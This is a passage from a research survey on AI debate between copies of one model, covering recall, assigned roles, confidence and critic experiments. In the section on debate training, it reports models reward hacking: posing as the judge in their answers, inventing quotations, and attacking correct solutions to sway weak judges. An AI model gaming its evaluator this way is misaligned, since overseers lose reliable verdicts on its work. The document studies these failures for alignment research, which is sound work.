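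Her claim helps him on average only if (1 − p)r is greater than pm. Suppose p = 0.8 and r = 0.4. If m = 0.05, his chance of recalling the fact rises from 80% to 84%, but if m = 0.2, it falls to 72%. He has more to lose on familiar subjects, where he would usually have recalled the fact without her. If p = 0.2 and r is still 0.4, his chance rises from 20% to 48% even with m = 0.2, although r is probably lower for obscure facts.

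In the crossed-cue experiment, the incorrect token changed the model's answer 63–89% of the time, slightly more often than the correct token did. Many of these changes did little harm, because the models had already been wrong on nearly all the questions where both tokens changed the answer. But in a broader check, Llama models' overall accuracy fell when Sok and colleagues gave them a plausible wrong token.

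The danger in a debate is probably smaller than these experiments suggest. Bob has to continue from a wrong token at the start of his own reply, but Alice's claim is presented to him as an opponent's. The models that followed false passages also had no reason to suspect the source, whereas Bob's prompt tells him to look for errors. Telling a model to take a side has other effects, though.

As a precaution, Bob could write down what he can recall before he reads Alice's speech. Her claim could still remind him of something, but it would be less likely to displace what he had already recalled. However, he might then stick to any mistake in his notes.

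### From recognition to refutation

Even if Bob recognises that a claim is false, he has to show the judge why. In the Olympics example, if he says only "it wasn't London", the judge has just his word against Alice's. The date of London's first Games would give the judge something to check, but Bob also has to recall that date.

Recognising the right answer doesn't help a model much in finding it, either. Sok and colleagues had the smaller Llama model try 36 possible first characters for each answer and choose the result it was most confident in. At least one result was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong answer. So Bob might recognise Paris if someone said it but fail to find it by going through the possibilities himself.

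Alice can also withhold the cue by being vague and not naming a city. Cross-examination, the rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, would help Bob here. Besides exposing contradictions, it makes the copy supply details, and each detail is another cue for him.

How much Bob gains from recognition also depends on the rules of the debate. If he has to explain what is wrong with a claim, a suspicion mainly helps him decide where to look, especially if he can search for sources. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to estimate each claim's probability, so he can use a suspicion directly by giving the claim a lower probability. But that probability has to be accurate, and a model that favours the truth in 60–67% of cases, as in the crossed-cue test, can justify only a small adjustment.

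## How an assigned side or persona changes what an instance says and believes

Two instances of one model are most alike when they receive the same question in the same words. They will then usually choose the same answer and have nothing to argue about, so most versions of debate give them different roles. Arnesen and colleagues describe debate as two copies of a model defending alternative answers, which means the method gives otherwise identical debaters different contexts.

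### Why identical debaters need something to set them apart

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) argues that two debaters will tend to agree if they run on the same network and answer at the same time. Early in training they agree because they are the same network, and late in training because they have settled on a good answer. When they agree, neither can win, so the debate provides no training signal.

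Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time. Two instances will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the split is 99% to 1%, they will agree 98% of the time.

The discussion produced several ways to make the debaters differ.

- The second debater answers after the first and has to say something different. If the first has already taken the best answer, the second must defend a worse one, and a judge who knows the order can favour the first debater without listening. Hiding the order helps, unless the debaters can find signs of who went first and point them out.
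- The rules push the two answers apart without favouring either. Both debaters may then end up defending something false.
- The organisers draw answers repeatedly until two differ, as Rohin Shah suggested. This takes about six pairs on average in the 90% example and about 50 in the 99% example. Abramdemski worried that training would teach the model to ignore any added randomness, since most random changes make an answer worse.
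- The organisers assign the sides in advance, so that one debater argues for "yes" and the other for "no". Vanessa Kosoy had always understood debate this way.

Abramdemski thought assigned sides removed most of the difficulty but changed what debate has to achieve. A debater with an assigned side can't choose to give the true answer, so it no longer makes sense to ask whether both debaters will be honest at equilibrium. Debate succeeds instead if false claims usually come to light before it ends.

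After redrawing, each debater defends an answer it produced itself, and its notes may contain reasons for that answer. When sides are assigned, one debater often has to defend an answer the model would rarely give.

### Recall, disclosure and belief

Suppose a prompt tells Bob to argue that a drug works, and the weights store the fact that a journal retracted the main trial, but Bob never mentions the retraction. His role could have caused this in three ways.

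- Recall: he wrote notes about the drug's benefits, and the retraction never came up.
- Disclosure: he recalled the retraction and left it out because it would help Alice.
- Belief: he recalled it but came to think that the drug works anyway.

The judge hears the same speech in each case, so experiments that measure only speeches or verdicts cannot distinguish these effects. With access to Bob's notes, Alice would find the retraction if he had withheld it or argued it away, but not if he had never recalled it.

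### Lies and sincere mistakes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that most debate experiments treat lying as defending the answer a dataset marks as wrong. Lying also requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. A debater who sincerely believes a false answer may argue for it as effectively as an opponent argues for the truth. Even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, that is no reason to expect a sincere but mistaken debater to lose.

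Some refutations work whether a debater is lying or sincerely mistaken. If Alice says that London hosted the 1900 Olympics, her opponent can point out that London first hosted the Games in 1908. But a method that looks for dishonesty will miss a sincere mistake. Irving and colleagues hoped that sharing activations would make intentional lies easy to discover, but this would not help if Alice believed her claim. Cross-examination may also work less well, because a debater repeating a false belief stored in the weights could give the same details every time.

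Shared weights make sincere mistakes harder to catch, since Bob probably has the same false belief as his opponent. If he does, and the organisers assign him the true answer, he has to defend an answer he believes is false. Bob is then the one lying by Carro and colleagues' definition, even though his answer is correct.

To separate lies from mistakes, researchers need to know what a model believes when it has no side to defend. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the stance its ordinary helpful-assistant persona consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers collected five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the assistant's answers matched the truth. They counted a statement the model made in another role as a lie if it contradicted the default belief.

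This definition is practical, but it would also count an instance as lying if it had changed its mind through reasoning. The helpful assistant is also a role, so the test compares one role with another.

### Arguing for and against the model's own view

Carro and colleagues tested whether debaters do better when they argue for what they already think. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each of four models every question five times and took the most common answer as the model's prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its view, leaving 145 questions.

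The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every debate was between two different models. The results below come from debates in which both sides spoke at the same time and each model argued both answers.

| Pairing | Win rate of the first-named model |
|---|---|
| o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% |
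| o3 against GPT-4o | 69% |
| o3 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o | 56% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% |

Two copies of one model would not have these differences in skill, so it is more relevant to compare a model arguing for its own view with the same model arguing against it. Carro and colleagues rated each model separately in each case, using the Elo system from chess, and all four were more persuasive when arguing for their own view. In debates where the models spoke in turn, Claude was about as persuasive as o3 when each defended its own view. Claude's overall rating was much lower than o3's because Claude did worse when arguing against its own view.

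Argument quality showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that another model had written for opposite answers to the same question, and tended to rate the argument against that model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

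The opinions of the judge, Haiku, may explain some of the persuasive advantage. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku's verdicts on a given question favoured the same answer 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters changed. Some of the questions were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they do not have. Haiku probably agreed with the debaters on many of these, so a model defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too, and could win more often without making better arguments.

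If the advantage is real, it matters a great deal when a model debates itself. On a yes-or-no question, one instance always argues for the model's prior view and the other always argues against it. Let a be the share of questions on which the prior view is right, and s the chance that the side defending it wins. If nothing else affected the verdict, the truth would win with probability

as + (1 − a)(1 − s).

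With a = 0.9 and s = 0.7, the true answer wins 66% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on questions the model gets wrong. Asking the model directly would give the right answer 90% of the time. Debate can improve on that only if the evidence raised makes the true answer win more often when the model's prior view is false.

Carro and colleagues also let models choose which side to defend. When a prompt described a judge likely to disagree with a model's prior view, the model often chose the judge's presumed side. Without a description of the judge, it rarely chose to defend a side it disagreed with. The prompt asked which answer the model wanted to defend, not which was right, so these switches are better evidence of strategy than of changed belief.

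### Confidence when a model debates itself

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate copies of themselves on six policy questions. Each debater gave three speeches and, after each one, bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' bets should average 50.

| What the debaters knew | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates with both sides above 75% |
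|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Their opponent was equally capable, and both would see the bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Their chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

In the first version, the two debaters' final bets added up to about 150% on average. Even debaters who knew their chances were equal became more confident as the debate went on.

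Each debater placed its bet just after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so the two had different information. A well-calibrated debater would still allow for the speech it had not seen, especially if it knew its opponent was a copy of itself.

The bets in the first and last rows were private, so the debaters had little reason to bluff. This lets the experiment separate disclosure from the other effects better than Carro and colleagues' verdicts do. It does not show whether the role changed what the debaters recalled or believed. A debater can also expect to win with a claim it thinks is false, so a high bet doesn't establish that it believes the claim.

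One variation suggests that recall plays some part. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might, average confidence rose by only three points over the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with the usual 11 points in self-debates. The models could apparently think of opposing arguments when prompted, but otherwise gave them too little weight.

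The 2018 version of debate can end when one agent resigns because it has nothing useful left to say. If both debaters are overconfident and expect to win, neither is likely to resign. The judge also learns little from a debater's stated confidence if being assigned a side is enough to raise it.

The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and some were much better calibrated than others. In the standard self-debates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's initial confidence averaged 56%, and a small DeepSeek model's averaged 77%.

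### Whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true

To look for changes in belief inside a model, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. They included examples from an "opposite day" prompt, which tells the model to answer falsely, so that the probe would not just learn which answer the model was supposed to give.

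They then gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed each side's part, the probe switched back and forth between classing the claim to be conscious as factual and classing the denial as factual, matching whichever side was speaking.

The change was mostly limited to the subject of the conversation. In another script, a model makes increasingly strange claims about chakras, the body's supposed centres of spiritual energy. Gemma's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions, but from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

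Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play rather than changes in knowledge or belief. The representations changed back when the role changed, and replaying a script that Gemma had not written had much the same effect as a real conversation. The changes were much smaller when the model had just written a science-fiction story, where the pretence was obvious.

A model prompted to play Aristotle may deny that the Earth orbits the Sun, but probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) showed little change in what it represented as true. Giving a model examples of a character's statements or training it directly on them also had little effect. Training designed to give a model a lasting character had more effect, and the largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes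 it behave badly in general.

The two results may differ because playing Aristotle is an open pretence, like writing a story. A debate partly resembles both experiments, because the prompt openly assigns the debater an answer to defend, but the debater then spends several rounds defending it. Neither experiment tested a model trained to win debates, and Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that training can have a different effect from prompting.

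Whether the change is role-play or belief may not matter to a judge or opponent using a lie detector. If a probe classifies Alice's false claim as factual while she is defending it, the probe will not expose her. Letting Bob see her activations might therefore help him less than Irving and colleagues hoped, particularly on the topic of the debate.

### Personas and accuracy

A persona is a description of a character or expert for the model to imitate. Tests with known answers can show whether a persona affects what an instance recalls or works out, although an instance may also give a wrong answer because the character it is imitating would.

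Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that telling a model it was an expert lowered its score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. The short persona therefore changed the answer from right to wrong on at least 3.6% of questions, and on more if it also corrected some wrong answers.

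In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least three. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the possible outcomes when given the persona of a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

Personas improved some kinds of writing and made models refuse harmful requests more often. Unlike the other models, those trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, even one unrelated to the subject. This may be because the longer prompt led them to reason more.

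*Principled Personas* (2025) reports better results for expert personas, which often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. Irrelevant persona details, such as names and colours, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models tested. A role can therefore affect accuracy through details that the prompt writer thinks are unimportant.

In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a model playing a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tasks than when it played an able-bodied person. The weights were the same, so the model could do better than the lower score suggested. Accuracy alone does not show whether the persona disrupted the model's reasoning or the model was acting out a stereotype of someone who could not answer.

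Political personas change judgements as well as test scores. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a neutral persona endorsed few messages that used persuasion techniques, while partisan personas produced larger differences in which messages the models endorsed. Models without personas may be less prone to reason towards a preferred conclusion. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that when four studies in which people had reasoned this way about politics were repeated with models, the models did not show the same pattern. But the models were not asked to win an argument, as they would be in a debate.

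In many debates, both instances have the same persona, such as an expert debater, and only the assigned answer differs. Any general loss of accuracy from the persona would then affect both. Larger differences are more likely when the instances have different jobs, such as proposer and critic, even if the same weights were trained for both.

### When an instance abandons its role

A role can also have less effect than intended. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system in which AI advocates assess political statements from different points of view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to interpret 30 statements charitably, five times each, with a fact-check report in its context. It also scored how factual each statement was.

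Claude kept to the charitable role in every run when it gave a statement a positive score, in 51% of runs when the score was neutral, and in none when it was negative. As a critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash remained critical in most runs when it scored a statement negatively, but never when the score was neutral or positive. Mainstream economic research supports the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, and Gemini defended this claim in two of five runs even though it was assigned to criticise it.

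Dietrich concludes that a model's view of the facts can override its assigned role. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because the prompt gave priority to the fact-check. The advocates also produced the factual scores, so an advocate that turned against a statement might both criticise it and give it a low score. Adherence to the role also varied by model, with Mistral Large keeping to the charitable role in 67% of runs on the English statements, compared with 39% for Claude.

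An advocate that stops defending a false claim could help a judge. Many debate prompts, including Carro and colleagues', forbid the debater to concede, and training that rewards only wins would discourage conceding. A critic that abandons its role is more worrying if the model is wrong about the facts, because it may then endorse the mistake it is supposed to find.

### What swapping sides cancels

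Suppose an instance recalls the retracted trial 80% of the time when assigned to attack the drug and 50% of the time when assigned to defend it. If Alice and Bob swap sides over many debates, each recalls the trial 65% of the time on average, so neither copy has an advantage overall. But in each debate, the attacker is still more likely than the defender to recall it, by 80% to 50%.

This difference can help the judge. Only the attacker has a reason to mention the retraction, so the judge is more likely to hear about it if the attacker's role makes it easier to recall. A role does more harm if it keeps an instance from recalling facts that its own side needs, or makes the instance too confident to look for errors in its case.

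Having two copies of a model swap sides also doesn't remove any advantage a side has. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, according to AI judges whose verdicts were not very consistent. If two copies of one model swapped sides under those conditions, each would win half its debates, and the opposition would still win 70%. The same would happen if judges favoured whichever side matched the model's prior view.

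When two debaters have the same weights and their prompts differ only in the assigned answer, having them swap sides reruns the debate with new random draws. Changing which side speaks first is different, because it can change which side has the last word.

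## What debates between instances of one model have shown

Most early debates between copies of a model, including those of Khan and colleagues, were about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when models were trained to debate, but not when a model was trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, so having an opponent seems to matter.

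In those tests both debaters could read the whole story, so one could know little that the other did not. Several experiments from 2026 are more informative because the debaters have to solve problems, and the judge sees everything except their private reasoning.

### A critic checking its own model's solutions

Elasky and colleagues had one instance, the proposer, solve a problem and argue for its solution. A second instance of the same model, the critic, read the solution, decided whether it was right and argued for that verdict. A weaker model then judged the solution. The critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win, so the critic had no reason to attack a solution it thought was right. Its verdict is therefore a fairly direct measure of whether it could recognise an error.

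The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer from examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Working alone, the debater models solved 60–74% of the problems. As critics, they classified 76–91% of solutions correctly. This comparison makes the critics look better than they were, because a critic that approved every solution would have been right 60–74% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts, which give a clearer picture.

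| Debaters | Task | Both right | Only critic right | Only proposer right | Neither right | Wrong solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 61.7% | 29.2% | 0.8% | 8.3% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 70.2% | 19.2% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 54.5% | 21.9% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.7% | 20.2% | 49% |
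| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 64.7% | 15.1% | 3.0% | 17.3% | 47% |

An instance can therefore often find faults in an answer from its own model. The critics caught about half to three-quarters of the wrong solutions. In the mathematics results described earlier, when one instance of GPT-5.5 Pro failed, a second had the right answer only about 30% of the time. The tasks and models differ, but it makes sense that checking would succeed more often than solving the problem again, because a critic can show that a program fails without knowing how to write one that works.

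One programming task was to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program attempted this for any s of at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge had approved the same solution when it saw no critique. When the critic pointed out the error, the judge worked through n = 3 itself. The smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would have tried to build a tree with a total of 3.

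The proposer might have found the same fault if prompted to check its program, so the result does not show that the critic knew something the proposer could not have worked out. The two instances had different tasks and different input text, which may be enough to explain why only one of them noticed the fault.

### Errors that both instances miss

The critic approved a wrong answer from the proposer on 7–20% of the problems. Elasky and colleagues had another AI model review transcripts from four of the five pairings. In 85–100% of these cases, the critic had accepted the proposer's approach and looked for mistakes only within it. On a puzzle, for example, the critic may carefully apply the proposer's rule without checking whether it is the right rule.

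There are at least three possible explanations for a missed error. Reading the solution may have misled a critic that would otherwise have found the right approach. The critic may have missed the error by chance, and another run would have caught it. Or the model may be unable to find the error in any run. These results cannot distinguish between these explanations because they include only one critic's verdict on each solution.

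Critics also made mistakes that were not caused by missing knowledge. On one puzzle, a critic running on Opus 4.6 correctly worked out a row of the answer, matching the proposer's. It then misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7 and declared the solution wrong. When the proposer quoted the row again, the critic repeated its objection.

### When a good critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues measured whether the critic helped by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution and nobody replies. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They also estimated how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of summarising what the debaters said.

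| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

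Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. Since a better critic and a judge that checked its claims always occurred together, and there were only five pairings, it is hard to say how much each one matters.

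In one case from the gpt-oss pairing, the judge approved a faulty program even though the critic had identified an input that made it fail. For an input of 0, the proposer's program printed 4 when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special case for 0, and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

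The critic's first message did nearly all the work. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94–99% of the time. If hearing the other side reminded the debaters of anything new, it rarely changed the outcome. (Training might make more use of them.)

In another test, the proposer, critic and judge all ran on Qwen3.5-122B. The gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge could find most of the errors without help. But the judge still scored about five points higher with the critic's first message than it did unaided. Since the critic and judge had the same weights, the improvement came from having another instance take a second look.

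The same researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). With the gpt-oss models, debate helped on mathematics, although it had not helped on programming. They also found that judges relied heavily on the critic. On one measure of accuracy, three judges scored 78–90% when the critic was right and 47–56% when it was wrong. The problems the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. Still, a judge that relies on the critic offers little protection against errors that both debaters miss.

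### Many critiques of the same wrong answer

To tell whether a missed error is bad luck or a lasting gap, researchers need several critics to look at the same solution. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proof, and then 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker judge scored each solution together with each critique. Selecting the solutions and critiques that scored best roughly imitated what training would reward.

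Adding an ordinary critique generally led to more accurate solutions than using the judge alone. Replacing it with the strongest of ten critiques made almost no difference on average. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the strongest one. This fits the earlier point that fresh instances can make up for an unlucky output from one instance.

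The averages don't show how much the results differed between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques did help, because some critics found an input that made the program fail and others did not. The critics had the same weights, prompt and solution to examine, so their findings differed only by chance.

In one example, the program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. Two critics tried N = 2 and M = 1, for which the formula gives 6.

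- One critic also calculated 6, decided that the formula was right in this case, and never found a definite counterexample. The judge gave the wrong program a 59% chance of being correct.
- The other calculated 4 and announced that the formula had failed. The judge gave the program no chance.

The true value is 5. The second critic was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong value, and the judge did not notice the error. This is weak evidence that the second critic knew something the first did not, because both made arithmetic mistakes and the second critic's mistake happened to lead to the right conclusion.

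On another programming problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting the ones that scored best made the results worse. This looks more like an error that any instance of the model would miss. However, the debaters had to answer without written reasoning, to keep costs down. They often raised several imaginary flaws before settling on a real one, which probably made the judge suspicious. If the critics had been able to work through cases privately first, some might have found the counterexample.

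### Training one model to play both sides

The experiments so far used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the debaters learned from the results of their debates. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where a model learns to please the judge without getting better at the task.

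Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The same weights were used for Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. Neither could read the other's private reasoning. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

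For comparison, they trained Alice against the judge with no critic. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became less reliable. With Bob as the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice did not learn these tricks.

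Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. That is a gain of only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

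Neither role dominated when the word limit on Bob's critiques was between 50 and 150, although Bob sometimes could at 150. The researchers tested this by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%, before both levelled off. The researchers found no clear sign of the cycle of honesty and forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared.

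Training also erased some of the differences that prompts had produced. One prompt told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, whichever prompt he had, because conceding earned no reward. A prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers lost its effect in the same way. The wording of a debater's role may therefore matter less after training.

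The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave no improvement over having no critic. Results from Arcadia Alignment suggest that an ordinary prompted critic provides most of the benefit. But choosing the best of ten critiques applies much less pressure than a long training run, and it cannot produce tricks that the model would never have tried before training.

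### Why an unrestricted critic wins

Before Kenton and colleagues introduced word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost all problems. This could suggest that Bob knew things about Alice's solution that she did not, since he sees it finished and can search it for flaws in private.

But even if Bob had known everything, he could not have won so often by telling the truth. At the start of training, the model solved nearly two-thirds of the problems, so Alice's answers to most of them were probably correct, and many of Bob's wins must have been against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for these early runs, but they blame the judge's preference for long critiques, which explains Bob's wins much better than his knowledge does. A limit of 150 words restored the balance without changing what Bob knew, though that may be too few words to explain a subtle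 error.

They also tested directly whether Bob could tell right from wrong. They kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways:

1. In one version, he earned a reward for correctly saying whether her solution was right. He learned to do this reasonably well.
2. In the other, he earned a reward when the judge reached the right verdict. He improved only slowly.

The model could learn to recognise wrong answers but had much more trouble convincing the judge. The second task was also harder because Bob sometimes had to defend a correct solution against the judge's doubts. Even so, this is strong evidence that equal knowledge is not enough for a debater to refute its opponent, especially since it comes from mathematics, where showing someone an error should be easier than in most subjects.

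When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its written reasoning, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming she had misread the problem. Alice, Bob and the judge could all see the problem and the solution, so they all had the facts needed to expose these lies. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, even though she argued partly through capital letters and accusations.

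In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, in a similar way, and their critic did learn to exploit the judge. It attacked every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree in its first speech and call the solution incorrect in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

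The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was another instance of the debaters' own model. At the start of training, that judge could classify nearly all the solutions correctly, so it did not lack knowledge. The critic persuaded it against verdicts it would probably have reached alone. Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with the weaker judge it rose further than without a critic. Wells and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this because they report only one training run for each set-up.

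Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's tactics to rules that reward it for any rejection and let it speak last. Bob had the same rules in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge stayed reliable, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Longer turns may also have contributed, because turns in Wells and colleagues' experiment could run to 768 tokens, several times the longest critique Bob could write without a penalty. The problems were also easier for Wells and colleagues' model, which left the proposer less to learn and the critic fewer real errors to find.

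### Disagreement within and between model families

A critic that attacks everything is rewarded for doing so. Without that reward, instances of the same model tend to agree. Wells and colleagues found that when two debaters could each choose an answer, they often gave "essentially the same solution" and then agreed or argued about trivial details. This is one reason they used a proposer and a critic.

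Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, compared groups of identical models with groups of different models. The models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys without a judge, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. After each reply, a model reported how far it agreed with the argument it had just answered. Some replies followed a "hostile" instruction to stress-test the other model's position and not to agree without a good reason. The table covers discussions between two models.

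| Members | Strongly agree, no special instruction | Lean towards disagreeing, no special instruction | Strongly agree, hostile | Lean towards disagreeing, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra only | 87.3% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 69.7% | 23.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
| Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling | 66.7% | 21.0% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

Two instances of Terra agreed more often than two different models did. The hostile instruction made the Terra instances qualify their agreement but not disagree more often, while it doubled the rate of disagreement in the mixed group. More disagreement did not lead to many more changed answers. In every type of group, at least 92% of the models' final answers were the same as their first.

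These questions have no right answers, so the results don't directly measure what the models know. Qian also paired only Terra with itself, and two instances of Qwen or Inkling might disagree more than two instances of Terra do. Still, the experiment suggests that telling two instances to be critical may not produce much real opposition, which is a problem if debate relies on one of them to look for the other's mistakes.

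### Measuring what each debater knows

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposing claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They required each debater to argue consistently, partly because the two might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The AI judges' results were mixed. In one version, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

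This is useful evidence about judges, but it reveals little about the debaters' knowledge. Carro and colleagues cite benchmark leaderboards to argue that the debaters were more capable than the AI judges. Both debaters have the same leaderboard score, so the score cannot show whether the instance defending a true claim could recall the fact it needed. If a judge picked the false claim, the debater defending the true one might have lacked that fact, or used it and failed to persuade.

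None of the studies discussed here appears to have measured what both debaters knew on each question. Elasky and colleagues come closest, since their counts show how often the proposer and the critic were right about the same problem. But the proposer had to find a solution and the critic only had to assess one, so the counts compare two different abilities. Arcadia Alignment's repeated critiques show how much critics vary by chance, but only on a few problems.

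For a direct test, researchers could ask the model each question many times before the debate, using Alice's prompt for half of the runs and Bob's for the other half. This would estimate how likely each debater is to recall or work out the decisive fact. The debaters' notes would then show which of them had it in a particular debate. Keeping the judge and rules the same, researchers could compare how often the correct answer wins when both debaters have the fact, when only the debater defending that answer has it, and when only the opponent has it.

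## Whether debaters should be made more alike or more different

Designers can address gaps in the debaters' knowledge by making the debaters more different, running Alice and Bob on different models. Bob may then know something that Alice's model never learned, and the debaters may catch mistakes that two copies of one model would share. Designers can also make the debaters more alike by keeping the same weights and giving both the same notes, documents and chances to recall a fact. This helps when one copy has something the other lacks.

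### A theorem in favour of different models

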